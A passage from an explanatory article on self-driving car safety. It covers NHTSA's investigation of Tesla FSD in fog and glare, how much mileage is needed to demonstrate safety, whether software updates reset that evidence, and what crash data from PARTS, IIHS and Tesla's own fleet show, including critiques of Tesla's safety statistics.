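| Bad minutes missed | 10 | 60 |
| False alarms | 998 | 100 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 16% | 58% |

With the sensitive threshold, the driver gets a false alarm about every 100 minutes, and five out of six alarms are false. Drivers learn to ignore a warning like that, or complain about it. With the other threshold, the warnings are more believable, but the check misses six times as many dangerous minutes.

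Tesla has faced complaints of both kinds. On 2 July 2026, NHTSA closed a 2022 investigation into unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas, citing a low demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). In its letter about poor visibility, dated the same day, NHTSA asks what Tesla has changed since April 2023 to reduce false braking and slowing related to visibility, and whether those changes increased the number of real cases missed. It also asks why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert in 2024 from red to yellow and removed its chime. A quieter alert makes false alarms less annoying, but a driver who is looking elsewhere is more likely to miss a correct one.

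### How early a warning has to come

A correct warning is useful only if it leaves the driver enough room. Take a car travelling at 110 km/h, or 30.6 metres per second, towards a stopped vehicle. If the driver reacts in one second and brakes at 7 metres per second squared, the distance needed is

v × t + v² ÷ (2a) = 30.6 × 1 + 30.6² ÷ (2 × 7) ≈ 97 metres

The car covers 97 metres in about 3.2 seconds, so the warning has to come at least that long before the car would reach the stopped vehicle. If it comes two seconds before, the driver hits the vehicle at about 81 km/h. If it comes one second before, the car reaches the vehicle just as the driver starts to brake.

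These assumptions are favourable. A deceleration of 7 metres per second squared is hard braking on a good surface, and at 5 metres per second squared the distance rises to 124 metres. Each extra second the driver takes to look up, or the software takes to recognise the fog, adds 31 metres.

In thick fog, even an instant warning may be too late. If visibility is 60 metres, a driver with the same reaction time and brakes must be travelling at about 82 km/h or less to stop within that distance. The car has to slow down when it enters the fog, before there is any obstacle to detect.

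NHTSA asked Tesla for the figures needed for this calculation. They include the maximum distance at which FSD detects and classifies objects in clear weather, fog, smoke and glare, and the time between successive stages, from when the fog or glare first appears to the alert and the system switching off.

### The investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving

NHTSA opened investigation PE24031 on 17 October 2024, after four reports of crashes in which a Tesla using FSD entered sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One crash killed a pedestrian, and another involved a reported injury. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), the investigation covered about 2.4 million vehicles and would examine how FSD detects and responds to poor visibility, whether similar crashes had occurred, and what Tesla's updates had changed.

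Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021 and rely on cameras alone. It developed a degradation detection system at that time and sent it to cars as a software update. The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it under NHTSA's crash-reporting order on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the system the next day.

On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which covers about 3.2 million vehicles. By then it had counted nine crashes, with one death and one injury. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the summary that closed the first phase, reports that in the crashes investigators reviewed, FSD failed to detect common conditions that were impairing its cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers had revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each one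 FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

Those failures are worse in combination. If the system loses track of the vehicle ahead, a driver who is warned early can still respond, and a car that still detects that vehicle can brake even if it gives no warning. In these crashes the driver had little or no help from early warnings or automatic braking, and at motorway speed an alert "immediately before" a crash gives the driver much less than 3.2 seconds.

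The detector and the degradation check could fail together partly because they use the same camera images. Radar is much less sensitive to fog and light, so it gives the car another chance to find the vehicle. If radar detects an object that the cameras do not, the disagreement is also a sign that something is wrong.

Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, has argued that ordinary radar adds more noise than information and that cameras alone are safer. Radar does produce false detections, but Musk also conceded in private messages that "vision with high-resolution radar would be better than pure vision", according to Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026).

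The headline refers to an internal document that Tesla gave to NHTSA. NHTSA calls it relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. Electrek infers that it almost certainly shows radar detecting things that cameras miss, but this is a guess from the title, since Electrek had not seen the contents.

Tesla concluded from its own analysis that the updated degradation detection "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. Newsday (2026) reported that the update would have prevented those three, a much stronger claim than NHTSA's summary supports. An earlier alert could have affected a crash without preventing it, for example by giving the driver time to brake a little. Even if Newsday's report is right, the other six crashes would still have occurred. When it opened the engineering analysis, NHTSA was concerned about the detection system "both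 as originally deployed and later updated", and did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

The true number of crashes may be higher than nine. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its internal data and labelling had kept it from uniformly identifying crashes that occurred with FSD engaged, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting for part of the period. Investigators were also examining six more recent incidents that might be related. A count of crashes also does not give a crash rate. NHTSA has asked for monthly mileage with FSD on, but it would need the mileage in fog to calculate the risk in fog.

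In its letter of 2 July 2026, NHTSA made 24 requests, with answers due on 12 August. On 6 August, NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave Tesla until 23 September to answer eight of them, including those on the radar document, the details of each crash and the trade-offs from reducing false alarms. Answers on detection distances and the change to the alert were still due in August. At that point NHTSA had not decided whether FSD has a safety defect. If it finds a defect and Tesla does not issue a recall, a panel would consider whether to force one, according to *NHTSA expands probe of Tesla’s ‘full self-driving’ mode* (Marquette, 2026).

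### When an update widens the domain

Suppose the imaginary motorway system has always switched off in fog. Its manufacturer has years of fleet data, all from clear weather, showing one dangerous error per 10 million kilometres. An update then allows the system to work in fog, which makes up 2% of the distance driven. The table shows how the overall error rate depends on the error rate in fog (all figures are assumed).

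| Error rate in fog, compared with clear weather | Errors per 10 million km overall |
|---|---|
| The same | 1.0 |
| 10 times as high | 1.2 |
| 100 times as high | 3.0 |

The old data fit every row equally well because the system never drove in fog. Another billion kilometres in clear weather would not help to choose between the rows. In the middle row, the overall figure rises by less than a fifth, which a manufacturer could easily miss, even though a driver in fog faces ten times the old risk.

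An update can widen the range of conditions the system operates in without anyone editing the written ODD. The Volvo update that kept the steering active past motorway exits did this by changing when the system disengaged. Loosening the threshold of a degradation check has the same effect, because the car then continues in conditions where it used to warn the driver or hand over control.

Tesla's work on glare could have led to a change of this kind. In April 2025 the company said it had developed "direct photon-counting". According to NHTSA, Tesla claims that this capability eliminates the degradation glare causes in its cameras. If that is right, the old threshold would produce needless alarms, and Tesla would have good reason to relax it. NHTSA has asked whether Tesla has relaxed the threshold, and which combinations of hardware and software have the new capability. If a relaxed threshold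 reached a car whose camera had improved less than Tesla expected, the driver would get fewer warnings in glare that still hid the vehicle ahead. Neither tests in clear weather nor tests in glare on a car with different hardware would reveal this.

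## How many miles would prove safety, and does an update reset the count?

Counting a car's crashes on real roads avoids many of the problems described so far, because nobody has to set a pass mark for single images or show that a simulator produces realistic fog. But serious crashes are rare, so even a long record without one supports only a modest claim about safety. The record also comes from software that the manufacturer may replace next month.

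### What a clean record shows

Suppose that serious events occur independently of one another, at a constant rate of λ per mile. The chance of seeing none in n miles is then

P(no events) = e^(−λn)

The highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 0.05. Because e⁻³ is very nearly 0.05, that rate is

λ = 3 ÷ n

The calculation is the same as for the 60 wheelchair users in the detector test, with miles in place of people. Here, "95% confidence" means that if the true rate were above the limit, a record this clean would occur less than 5% of the time. It does not mean that the car has a 95% chance of being safe.

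In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives the distance the cars would have to drive without a death, 275 million miles. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take twelve and a half years to cover it. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries.

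Customers' cars cover the distance much faster. The assumed fleet of 3 million cars, which drives 30 billion miles a year with the system on, would pass 275 million miles in a little over three days. But this evidence comes only after customers and everyone near them have been exposed to the risk.

A record with no deaths is also hard to achieve. A car exactly as safe as the average American driver would average three deaths in 275 million miles, with a 1 in 20 chance of having none. A car ten times as safe would have about a 3 in 4 chance of having none.

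If deaths do occur, the manufacturer needs a much longer record. RAND estimates that showing a 20% improvement on human drivers takes about 5 billion miles. A car that really is 20% better would have about 43 deaths over that distance. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) compares RAND's estimate with Volvo's, which is 5 billion miles for a 50% improvement, and with that of Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance technology, which is 30 billion miles for a 99.9% improvement. It objects that all three use the normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. However, the inaccuracy makes little difference at 43 deaths, and Mobileye's published derivation instead uses the exact chance of seeing no accident.

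### Reading the Dutch figure

According to RDW, nearly 40,000 Teslas with Full Self-Driving (Supervised) have driven about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands since the approval, "without any relevant incidents". By the same formula, the rate of relevant incidents is below about one per 8 million kilometres.

RDW's explanation does not define "relevant", so it is unclear how reassuring that record is. It is impressive if the term covers every minor collision, but shows very little if the term covers only deaths. At the American rate, average drivers would be expected to have 0.16 deaths over 24 million kilometres, which means an 85% chance of having none. RDW also does not make clear whether the system was on for the whole distance. When it was on, a driver was supervising, so the limit applies to the driver and the software together.

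The formula also assumes one constant rate. Popov (2025), in *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic*, shows with constructed examples that using a single rate for mixed road conditions can make predictions too optimistic. If we assume that 2% of the Dutch distance was in fog, that is 480,000 kilometres. The limit for fog alone is one incident per 160,000 kilometres, 50 times the overall limit.

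### The reset argument

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) argues that the public will expect self-driving cars to be 1,000 times safer than human drivers. It puts the human rate at one fatal accident per million hours, so the target is one per billion hours, or 30 billion miles at 30 mph. It also argues that if the developer then changes a single line of the planning software, testing has to start again, because the change could have introduced a new failure.

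The estimate of 30 billion miles is, if anything, too low. A car exactly at the target rate would still have a 37% chance of driving that far without a fatal accident. Showing with 95% confidence that a car meets the target would take about 90 billion miles without one.

The Dutch record is weaker evidence for the same reason. RDW reports only a total distance, with no breakdown by software version. If, for example, three versions had each covered a third of that distance, the limit on the current version's incident rate would be one per 2.7 million kilometres instead of one per 8 million.

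Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at Mobileye do not apply the argument to sensing. Engineers can run a new detector on stored recordings because what the cameras record depends very little on the detector. Planning is different because other road users react to the car. A recording shows only how they reacted to the old planner, so it can't show how they would react if the new one pulled out earlier. A simulator has a similar weakness. It may predict the old planner's accident rate accurately and still not include how people respond to an odd manoeuvre that only the new planner makes.

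A manufacturer that retrains only the detector can therefore reuse much of its data, although it still has to run the new detector on that data. Retraining an end-to-end model can change the driving path directly, so the argument applies fully.

### Noticing that an update made things worse

A manufacturer might settle for a weaker claim, that the new version crashes no more often than the old one. Checking this still takes a lot of driving. Suppose the old version averages one crash per 5 million miles, engineers know this rate exactly, and the new version crashes 20% more often. Over a distance in which the old version would average μ crashes, the new one would average 1.2μ. Both counts vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about the square root of the average.

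Suppose the engineers accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of catching the 20% rise. The gap between the two averages then has to cover both margins:

0.2μ = 1.645 × √μ + 0.842 × √(1.2μ)

The solution is μ ≈ 165 crashes, or about 820 million miles. Over that distance the worse version has 198 crashes on average, so the update has caused 33 extra crashes by the time the engineers can expect to notice.

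The table repeats the calculation for other rises. The last column assumes a fleet of 300,000 cars, each driving 10,000 miles a year with the system on.

| Rise in crash rate | Crashes expected without the rise | Miles needed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 640 | 3.2 billion | 55 weeks |
| 20% | 165 | 820 million | 14 weeks |
| 50% | 30 | 150 million | Under 3 weeks |

If this manufacturer releases new software every four weeks, it will have released three updates after the worse version before the 14 weeks are up, so no version will drive the full 820 million miles. In four weeks the fleet drives 230 million miles, enough to reliably detect a rise of about 40% but not one of 20%.

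Small regressions can also add up. Four updates that each raise the crash rate by 5% raise it by 22% in total. If engineers compared each version with the one before, using four weeks of driving per version, they would miss any one of these rises about nine times in ten, and all four about two times in three. They are more likely to detect the combined rise if they also compare the newest version with a much older one.

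A larger fleet accumulates miles much faster. The assumed 3 million cars would cover 820 million miles in ten days, though those miles count as evidence only if the manufacturer learns of every crash. Even that fleet would need six months to drive the 15 billion miles in which 165 deaths would be expected at the human rate.

Assuming a known baseline also understates the distance needed. If engineers have to estimate the old version's rate from an equally long run, each version needs about twice the distance.

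### Carrying old evidence forward

IEC 61508, a general safety standard for electronic systems, accepts past operation as evidence only if the system and its conditions of use are identical. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, think it reasonable to call this too strict. Small changes can ruin a system's reliability but rarely do, so the old record should count as some evidence, though it is difficult to decide how much.

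In Bayesian statistics, an assessor starts with a probability for each possible crash rate and adjusts those probabilities as the miles come in. With few or no crashes to learn from, the answer depends heavily on the starting probabilities, and nobody can justify those in detail. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only a few beliefs that evidence can support, then reports the least favourable answer that any starting probabilities consistent with those beliefs would give.

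*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies this to RAND's question. If an assessor is 90% confident before road testing that a car is 100 times safer than human drivers, 69 million miles without a death are enough for 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as they are. If the assessor starts with only 10% confidence, the car needs 476 million miles without a death, well above RAND's 275 million.

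For an update, their theorem needs these inputs:

- p, the death rate that the new version has to beat, here the human rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles
- ε, the developers' own target, here 100 times lower
- θ, the confidence that the old version met that target, here 90%
- φ, the confidence that the new version is no worse than the old one
- n_A and n_B, the miles that the old and new versions have driven without a death

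It also needs a best possible death rate, which is so close to zero that it barely affects the numbers below. Confidence in the new version is then a ÷ (a + b + c), where

a = (θ + φ − 1) × e^(−ε(n_A + n_B))

b = (1 − θ) × e^(−p(n_A + n_B))

c = (1 − φ) × e^(−p × n_B)

The term a stands for the case in which both versions meet the target, b for the case in which neither is quite good enough, and c for the case in which the old version was almost perfect and the update spoiled it. Miles on the old version reduce b, but only miles on the new version reduce c, because an almost perfect old version would have had a clean record too.

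Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death. The table shows how far the new version must drive, also without a death, to reach 95% confidence.

| Confidence that the new version is no worse (φ) | New miles needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 177 million |

Zhao and colleagues give the last figure as about 170 million. Either way, it is more than twice what the old version needed, even though the assessor thinks the update is probably harmless. The assessor was 90% confident that the old version had met a very demanding target, but has no such belief about the new version and is only 80% confident that it is no worse than the old one.

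More miles driven by the old version help only up to a point. With φ at 99%, the new version needs no miles once the old one has driven about 93 million. But if the old version drives 30 billion miles without a death, the new one again needs miles of its own, about 160 million. Such a long clean record would be surprising even for a car that met the target, so it makes it more likely that the old version was almost perfect. The assessor's beliefs still allow for a bad update to such a car.

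Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, remove this effect by making the stronger assumption that φ stays the same however safe the old version was. More miles on the old version then never lower the guaranteed confidence in the new one. But before the new version has driven at all, that confidence cannot exceed φ, however many miles the old version has driven. An assessor who is 80% sure of the update can start with at most 80% confidence in the new version.

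The most recent work, *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026), considers an unchanged vehicle that moves from winter to summer driving in the same city. In its example, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure replace only about 120 summer ones, and the benefit of further winter scenarios levels off. The paper leaves software updates to future work.

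The result therefore depends on φ, which Salako and colleagues would base on how often similar changes have made similar systems worse. In their favourable example, engineers add an independent safety monitor, so the new system should fail only where the old one would have failed too. Retraining offers no such assurance, as the toy detector's missed cyclist showed. Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini add that a change made to improve performance need not improve safety.

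A manufacturer could point to its own history of updates instead. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of its updates make the car less safe, it would need 299 updates in a row without a regression, which would take 23 years at one update every four weeks. Confirming that none of the 299 was a regression would again take 820 million miles of driving for each update. Re-testing on recorded cases can supply better evidence, but the theorem doesn't include a method for turning the results into a value for φ, so the assessor has to choose one.

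### A shorter promise

*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) has the more modest goal of establishing confidence that a fleet will get through its next period of driving without a mishap. If an assessor is 92% sure at the start that the system has no fault that could cause a mishap, a period without mishaps gives 95% confidence that a further period five times as long will also be free of them.

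A manufacturer could use this to release an update in stages. It might send the new version to 10,000 cars for a week and, if there are no mishaps, to 50,000 cars for the next week. If that week also passes without a mishap, the fleet would have 60,000 mishap-free car-weeks, enough to support another 300,000 car-weeks.

The method suits a driverless truck in a mine better than a car on public roads. Bishop and colleagues do not expect anyone to be very confident that a consumer car's self-driving software is free of such faults. They add that the model holds only between upgrades, unless the manufacturer can show that an upgrade does not reduce safety. A single mishap destroys the confidence. At one crash per 5 million miles, we would expect about two crashes in the first two weeks of this staged release even if the update had changed nothing. The manufacturer would therefore have to restrict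 the method to much rarer events, and a short trial provides little evidence about those.

### Counting near misses instead

Emergency-braking activations and driver takeovers are far more common than crashes, and engineers call them surrogates when they use them to estimate crash risk. If emergency braking activates once every 50,000 miles (an assumed figure), the fleet of 300,000 cars would record 165 activations in about 8 million miles, which it drives in a day. Engineers could therefore detect a 20% rise in activations almost immediately.

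The link to crashes is

crashes per mile = activations per mile × crashes per activation + crashes per mile without an activation

Activations are a good surrogate for crashes if the share that end in a crash stays the same between versions and few crashes happen without an activation. Suppose a car crashes once every 5 million miles, every crash follows an activation, and one activation in 100 ends in a crash. An update then halves the activation rate, but one in 40 of the remaining activations ends in a crash. The car now crashes once every 4 million miles, 25% more often than before, even though the surrogate has improved by half.

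If the emergency brake uses the retrained detector, the number of activations could fall because the detector now misses more pedestrians. Engineers can avoid part of this problem by counting hard braking with an accelerometer, which the update does not affect, but that count still leaves out pedestrians for whom neither the car nor the driver braked.

A total also counts necessary and false activations together. An update that removes 100 false activations and adds 50 necessary ones lowers the total by 50, even though the car is getting into more dangerous situations. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) found that records can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions if they do not separate missed hazards from false alarms, even when an assessor tries to use them cautiously. To tell whether braking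 was necessary, engineers have to reconstruct what would have happened without it, because a safe outcome could have followed either way. The reconstruction depends on a model of how everyone would have moved.

Another weakness of counting takeovers in a Level 2 car is that the count can fall because the driver is paying less attention. Zhao and colleagues consider the trend in takeovers useful for planning tests but unsuitable as a basis for safety decisions. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues doubt that near accidents predict accidents in rare, difficult cases. They also note that a developer can reduce takeovers by testing on easy roads.

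Tesla reports 74–84% fewer emergency-braking activations with Full Self-Driving than in manual driving with active safety features, but only 40–69% fewer major collisions, so braking activations, as a surrogate for crashes, overstate the difference. Engineers need crash data from a new version to check whether this relationship holds for it, but the purpose of using a surrogate is to avoid waiting for that data. They can pool crashes from many earlier versions to estimate an average relationship, but the new version may not follow it.

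## What do crash and fleet data show?

Studies of millions of cars have found that emergency braking roughly halves the rate at which cars run into the vehicle ahead. There is much less evidence on systems that steer and control speed continuously. The largest dataset on these systems comes from Tesla, which compiled it to win approval in Europe.

### Automatic emergency braking

The biggest studies come from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), in which 11 carmakers share data with NHTSA. *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) uses equipment data from nine of the carmakers, covering 98 million cars from model years 2015 to 2023. Analysts matched the cars to police reports from 16 states and found 7.7 million that had crashed, 2.1 million of them in crashes relevant to the features under study.

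The researchers did not have each car's mileage, so they could not calculate crashes per mile. They used a method called quasi-induced exposure, which assumes that emergency braking has no effect on how often other drivers run into the back of a car. Those crashes then show roughly how much driving each group of cars does:

reduction = 1 − (striking ÷ struck, with the system) ÷ (striking ÷ struck, without it)

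Suppose that cars without emergency braking hit the car ahead 100 times for every 100 times that someone hits them from behind. If cars with emergency braking hit the car ahead 51 times for every 100 times that someone hits them from behind, the reduction is 49%. PARTS also adjusted for the driver's age, alcohol, weather, light, speed limit and other factors. The table gives its estimates, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

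| Equipment and type of crash | All crashes | Moderate injury or worse | Serious injury or death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking; hitting the car ahead | 49.1% (48.5–49.7) | 55.3% (53.8–56.8) | 41.8% (36.2–46.9) |
| Pedestrian emergency braking; hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or similar | 8.5% (3.6–13.2), injury crashes only | 7.9% (2.1–13.3) | 10.0% (1.5–17.8) |
| Lane-departure warning and lane keeping; leaving the road | 5.3% (3.1–7.4) | 9.2% (5.1–13.2) | Not significant |
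| The same, plus lane centring; leaving the road | 4.4% (1.3–7.4) | 10.6% (4.9–15.9) | 12% (0.9–21.2) |

The benefit in the first row is smaller for the worst crashes. PARTS suggests that these often involve high speeds or impaired drivers, which emergency braking was not designed for. Both were present in the Philadelphia BlueCruise crash. The systems have improved, with the reduction in crashes rising from 45.5% for model years 2015–2017 to 51.6% for 2021–2023. They work less well in bad weather and on full-size pickups. An earlier analysis of the same data, PARTS's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025), found that equipped cars had about 4% fewer of these crashes for every 1,000 pounds less they weighed.

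The method can hide harm from false braking. If a car brakes for no reason and the driver behind hits it, the crash counts as "struck". That makes the car appear to have done more driving, so emergency braking looks more effective. If false braking raised the number of struck cars by 5% (an assumed figure), the true reduction would be about 47% instead of 49%. PARTS cites comparisons with actual mileage that support its assumption. An IIHS study of pickups avoided the problem by counting crashes per registered vehicle and still found a 43% reduction in rear-end crashes, according to F&I and Showroom's *Automatic brakes cut crashes, studies say*.

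Estimates for pedestrians vary much more. IIHS's *Advanced driver assistance* gives a 27% reduction in pedestrian crashes, about three times the PARTS estimate. The two are not quite comparable because PARTS included cyclists and some of its cars without pedestrian braking had ordinary emergency braking. Findings on pedestrian braking at night also conflict. An IIHS analysis of more than 1,500 crashes found no benefit at night on unlit roads, according to Streetsblog USA's *STUDY* (2022), whereas *Analysis of real word safety benefits of pedestrian autonomous emergency braking* (2026) estimates a larger benefit at night than by day. This conflict is unresolved, though different generations of equipment might explain it.

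National totals do not help us choose between these estimates. US pedestrian deaths fell by nearly 11% in the first half of 2025, according to Axios' *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims* (2026), but the report accompanying the figures did not attribute the fall to any one cause.

### Partial automation

IIHS (2024) and its affiliate, the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), found little evidence that Level 2 systems prevent crashes. IIHS president David Harkey compared partial automation to "power windows or heated seats". The clearest evidence came from model year 2013–2017 BMWs and 2017–2019 Nissan Rogues.

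HLDI compared insurance claims for BMW and Mini cars with different driver assistance packages. Emergency braking lowered claims for damage to other people's property by 13%, according to Edmunds' *IIHS finds automation does little to make your car safer*. A package that added adaptive cruise control lowered them by 25%. The most advanced package, which also had lane centring, lowered them by almost the same amount. On these figures, adaptive cruise control may help, but lane centring added no measurable benefit.

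HLDI's data come from insurers of 85% of private cars in the United States, but the data do not show whether partial automation was in use or what kind of road the car was on. Drivers use partial automation mostly on fast roads, so a large number of minor low-speed claims could hide a benefit there, as Work Truck notes. Jessica Cicchino of IIHS therefore examined police reports from 17 states, looking only at front-to-rear and lane-departure crashes, which partial automation might prevent.

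Nissan Rogues with collision warning and emergency braking had 49% fewer front-to-rear crashes, and those that also had adaptive cruise control had 54% fewer. Edmunds reports even larger reductions for cars with partial automation, but IIHS did not attribute any additional benefit to the automation. Cicchino told Automotive Dive that people should think of these systems as "convenience features, not safety features".

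The newer PARTS study found much the same with far more cars. Adding lane centring to lane keeping changed the reduction in road-departure crashes from 5.3% to 4.4%, a difference well within the margin of error. However, PARTS had data only on the equipment each car had when it left the factory. If drivers had lane centring on for a fifth of the driving in which such crashes happen, and it prevented a quarter of them when on, cars with the feature would have only 5% fewer of these crashes. The same average could also come from a feature that helps some drivers and harms others.

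Given these studies, Level 2 equipment, as people actually use it, is unlikely to improve safety nearly as much as emergency braking does. The studies cannot measure how safe a car is while the system is steering, and the systems they cover are much less capable than the newest ones.

### Tesla's collision rates

Tesla can record when Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is on, and it has published the results in its evidence for European approval. Between January and October 2025, cars with Tesla's current hardware drove about 1.9 billion miles in North America with FSD on. Tesla counts a collision as "major" if it sets off an airbag or another restraint that cannot be reset. A "minor" collision changes the car's speed by at least 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds but sets off no such restraint.

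Tesla compares collision rates using an incidence rate ratio:

rate ratio = (collisions ÷ miles with FSD) ÷ (collisions ÷ miles driven manually)

The table compares major-collision rates on each type of road for Teslas using FSD and Teslas driven manually with active safety features such as emergency braking. On highways, Teslas using FSD had 142 major collisions in 1,206 million miles, while those driven manually had 2,430 in 11,409 million miles. The rate with FSD was therefore 45% lower.

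| Road | FSD collisions | Rate per million miles, FSD | Rate per million miles, manual | Rate ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 142 | 0.118 | 0.213 | 0.55 (0.46–0.66) |
| Arterial (main through roads) | 29 | 0.144 | 0.459 | 0.31 (0.22–0.45) |
| Urban collector (busier town streets) | 162 | 0.383 | 0.760 | 0.50 (0.43–0.59) |
| Local access | 49 | 0.597 | 0.999 | 0.60 (0.45–0.79) |

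These are the 40 to 69% reductions that Tesla reports. The intervals are all well below 1, so chance is a poor explanation for the differences.

Tesla also compares FSD with its own cars that lack active safety features, which gives larger reductions, of 71 to 90%. These cars are mainly early Model S and Model X vehicles, and Tesla presents them as typical of the average car on the road. But newer Teslas have also improved in other ways, including emergency braking, so the reductions can't be attributed to FSD alone.

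FSD's advantage is smaller when it is compared with European drivers, because among Teslas with active safety features, manual driving is safer in Europe than in North America. The ratio of North American FSD's crash rate to that of European manual driving was 1.00 on highways and 0.96 on local roads, so there is no clear difference on either. FSD still had a lower rate on arterials (0.57) and urban collectors (0.84). This comparison mixes two continents, so it does not predict how FSD would do in Europe, but it shows how much the size of the benefit depends on which drivers Tesla chooses for comparison.

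### What else could explain the difference?

Drivers choose when to switch FSD on. If they choose easier driving, the collision rate will be lower even if the software does nothing for safety. A factor that affects both the choice and the risk is called a confounder, and Tesla lists four that its fleet comparisons do not control for:

- traffic density
- weather and road surface
- time of day and lighting
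- the difficulty of the situation, such as roadworks or turns across traffic

Tesla describes the results as "observational associations" and accepts that these factors could bias them.

Tesla separates its results by type of road. With all roads pooled, the major-collision rate with FSD is 61% lower than in manual driving. But 63% of FSD miles were on highways, where collisions are rarest, compared with 46% of manual miles. If people had driven manually on the same mix of roads as FSD, the difference would shrink to 49%.

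Weather and light could have a similar effect within one type of road. Suppose collisions are five times as frequent in bad conditions, which make up 30% of manual miles but only 10% of FSD miles. If FSD made no difference at all to safety, its rate would still be 36% lower:

(0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5) ÷ (0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 5) = 1.4 ÷ 2.2 = 0.64

The bias could also make FSD look less safe than it is, if drivers switch it on when they are tired or traffic is heavy. Tesla could reduce the uncertainty by matching its records to weather reports and the time of day, but says it cannot currently do this directly for the whole fleet.

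The cars and their owners may also differ between the FSD and manual groups. Tesla limits the FSD figures to its current hardware, but describes the manual group in the collision study only as cars with active safety features. Its lane-change study has a better control group: cars with the same hardware whose owners had enabled FSD. On highways, Tesla recorded 8 minor collisions in 163 million lane changes with FSD and 528 in 106 million manual ones, a 99% lower rate with FSD. Software alone is unlikely to explain so large a difference. Owners who have FSD may change lanes manually in the situations where they trust it least.

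Even a perfect comparison would, like the Dutch record, measure the driver and the software together.

### What zero collisions in Europe can establish

Tesla's engineers also drove more than 793,000 miles with FSD in eight European countries, with no major or minor collisions "due to" the system's performance. (The same evidence elsewhere gives the total as about 994,000 miles.) Applied to 793,000 miles, the formula for a record without events puts the rate of such collisions below about one per 264,000 miles.

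European drivers of Teslas with active safety features do much better than that limit. On the same mix of roads, they would have about one major or minor collision per 970,000 miles. Over 793,000 miles, they would average 0.8 collisions and have a 44% chance of having none. FSD's European record is therefore compatible with FSD being much safer than those drivers, equally safe, or more than three times as dangerous.

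A count of collisions that FSD caused leaves out those that other drivers caused, whereas the rates for manual driving include both. Trained operators supervised the European tests, and they may catch more errors than customers do.

The test cars' emergency brakes activated far less often than those of manually driven Teslas on highways, arterials and urban collectors. On local roads there was no sign of a benefit, with 683 activations per million miles for the test cars and 654 for the manually driven ones. In North America, activations on such roads were 84% lower with FSD. The European figure rests on only 37 activations and is very uncertain, but it is a reason not to assume that the North American ratios will hold in Europe.

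Tesla also reports no safety-critical events in more than 230,000 "scenario tests" in six European cities. These tests came from 611 drives along six fixed routes, so the cars met the same junctions and crossings repeatedly. As with SMIRK's many images of one boy, the evidence is less varied than the number of tests suggests.

Those tests counted as failures if the safety driver had to step in to keep the car safe or to prevent a traffic violation. Drivers stepped in at about one traffic light in 40 (846 of 34,024) and one stop sign in 14 (191 of 2,707). Tesla classes none of these failures as safety-critical, but they show how much the clean record depended on supervision.

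### Version 13 changed where people drove

Tesla credits software updates with making FSD safer. Between 2024 and 2025, major collisions per mile fell by about 40% on arterials and 43% on urban collectors and local roads, though only the fall on urban collectors was statistically significant. On highways the rate rose by 17%, which could easily be due to chance. Manual driving showed no comparable improvement.

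But drivers were also using the system differently. FSD mileage grew about 4.5 times, and the share of those miles driven away from highways rose from 32% to 37%. Tesla attributes that shift to version 13, released at the end of 2024. That update may have changed both how the software behaved and the roads on which people trusted it.

Across all roads, the major-collision rate fell by 20%. It would have fallen by 26% if drivers had kept the same mix of roads as in 2024, so the shift to harder roads hid part of the improvement. This correction is possible only because Tesla published mileage by type of road. If version 13 also changed how often people used FSD in rain, at night or on quieter streets, nobody outside the company can correct for it, and the improvement on urban collectors might be larger or smaller than it appears.

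### The dispute over Tesla's statistics

On 15 June 2026, Reuters reported that Tesla had given RDW misleading safety statistics while seeking approval. According to NL Times' *Researchers say Tesla overstated self-driving safety claim in Dutch approval process* (2026), the letter that began the process in November 2024 linked to the safety report Tesla publishes. Tesla has claimed that FSD is up to ten times safer than human drivers, but the researchers Reuters consulted called that figure inflated.

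A day later, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal asked NHTSA to examine Tesla's claims. Their letter, published by Markey's office (2026), draws on the Reuters reporting and makes four statistical objections.

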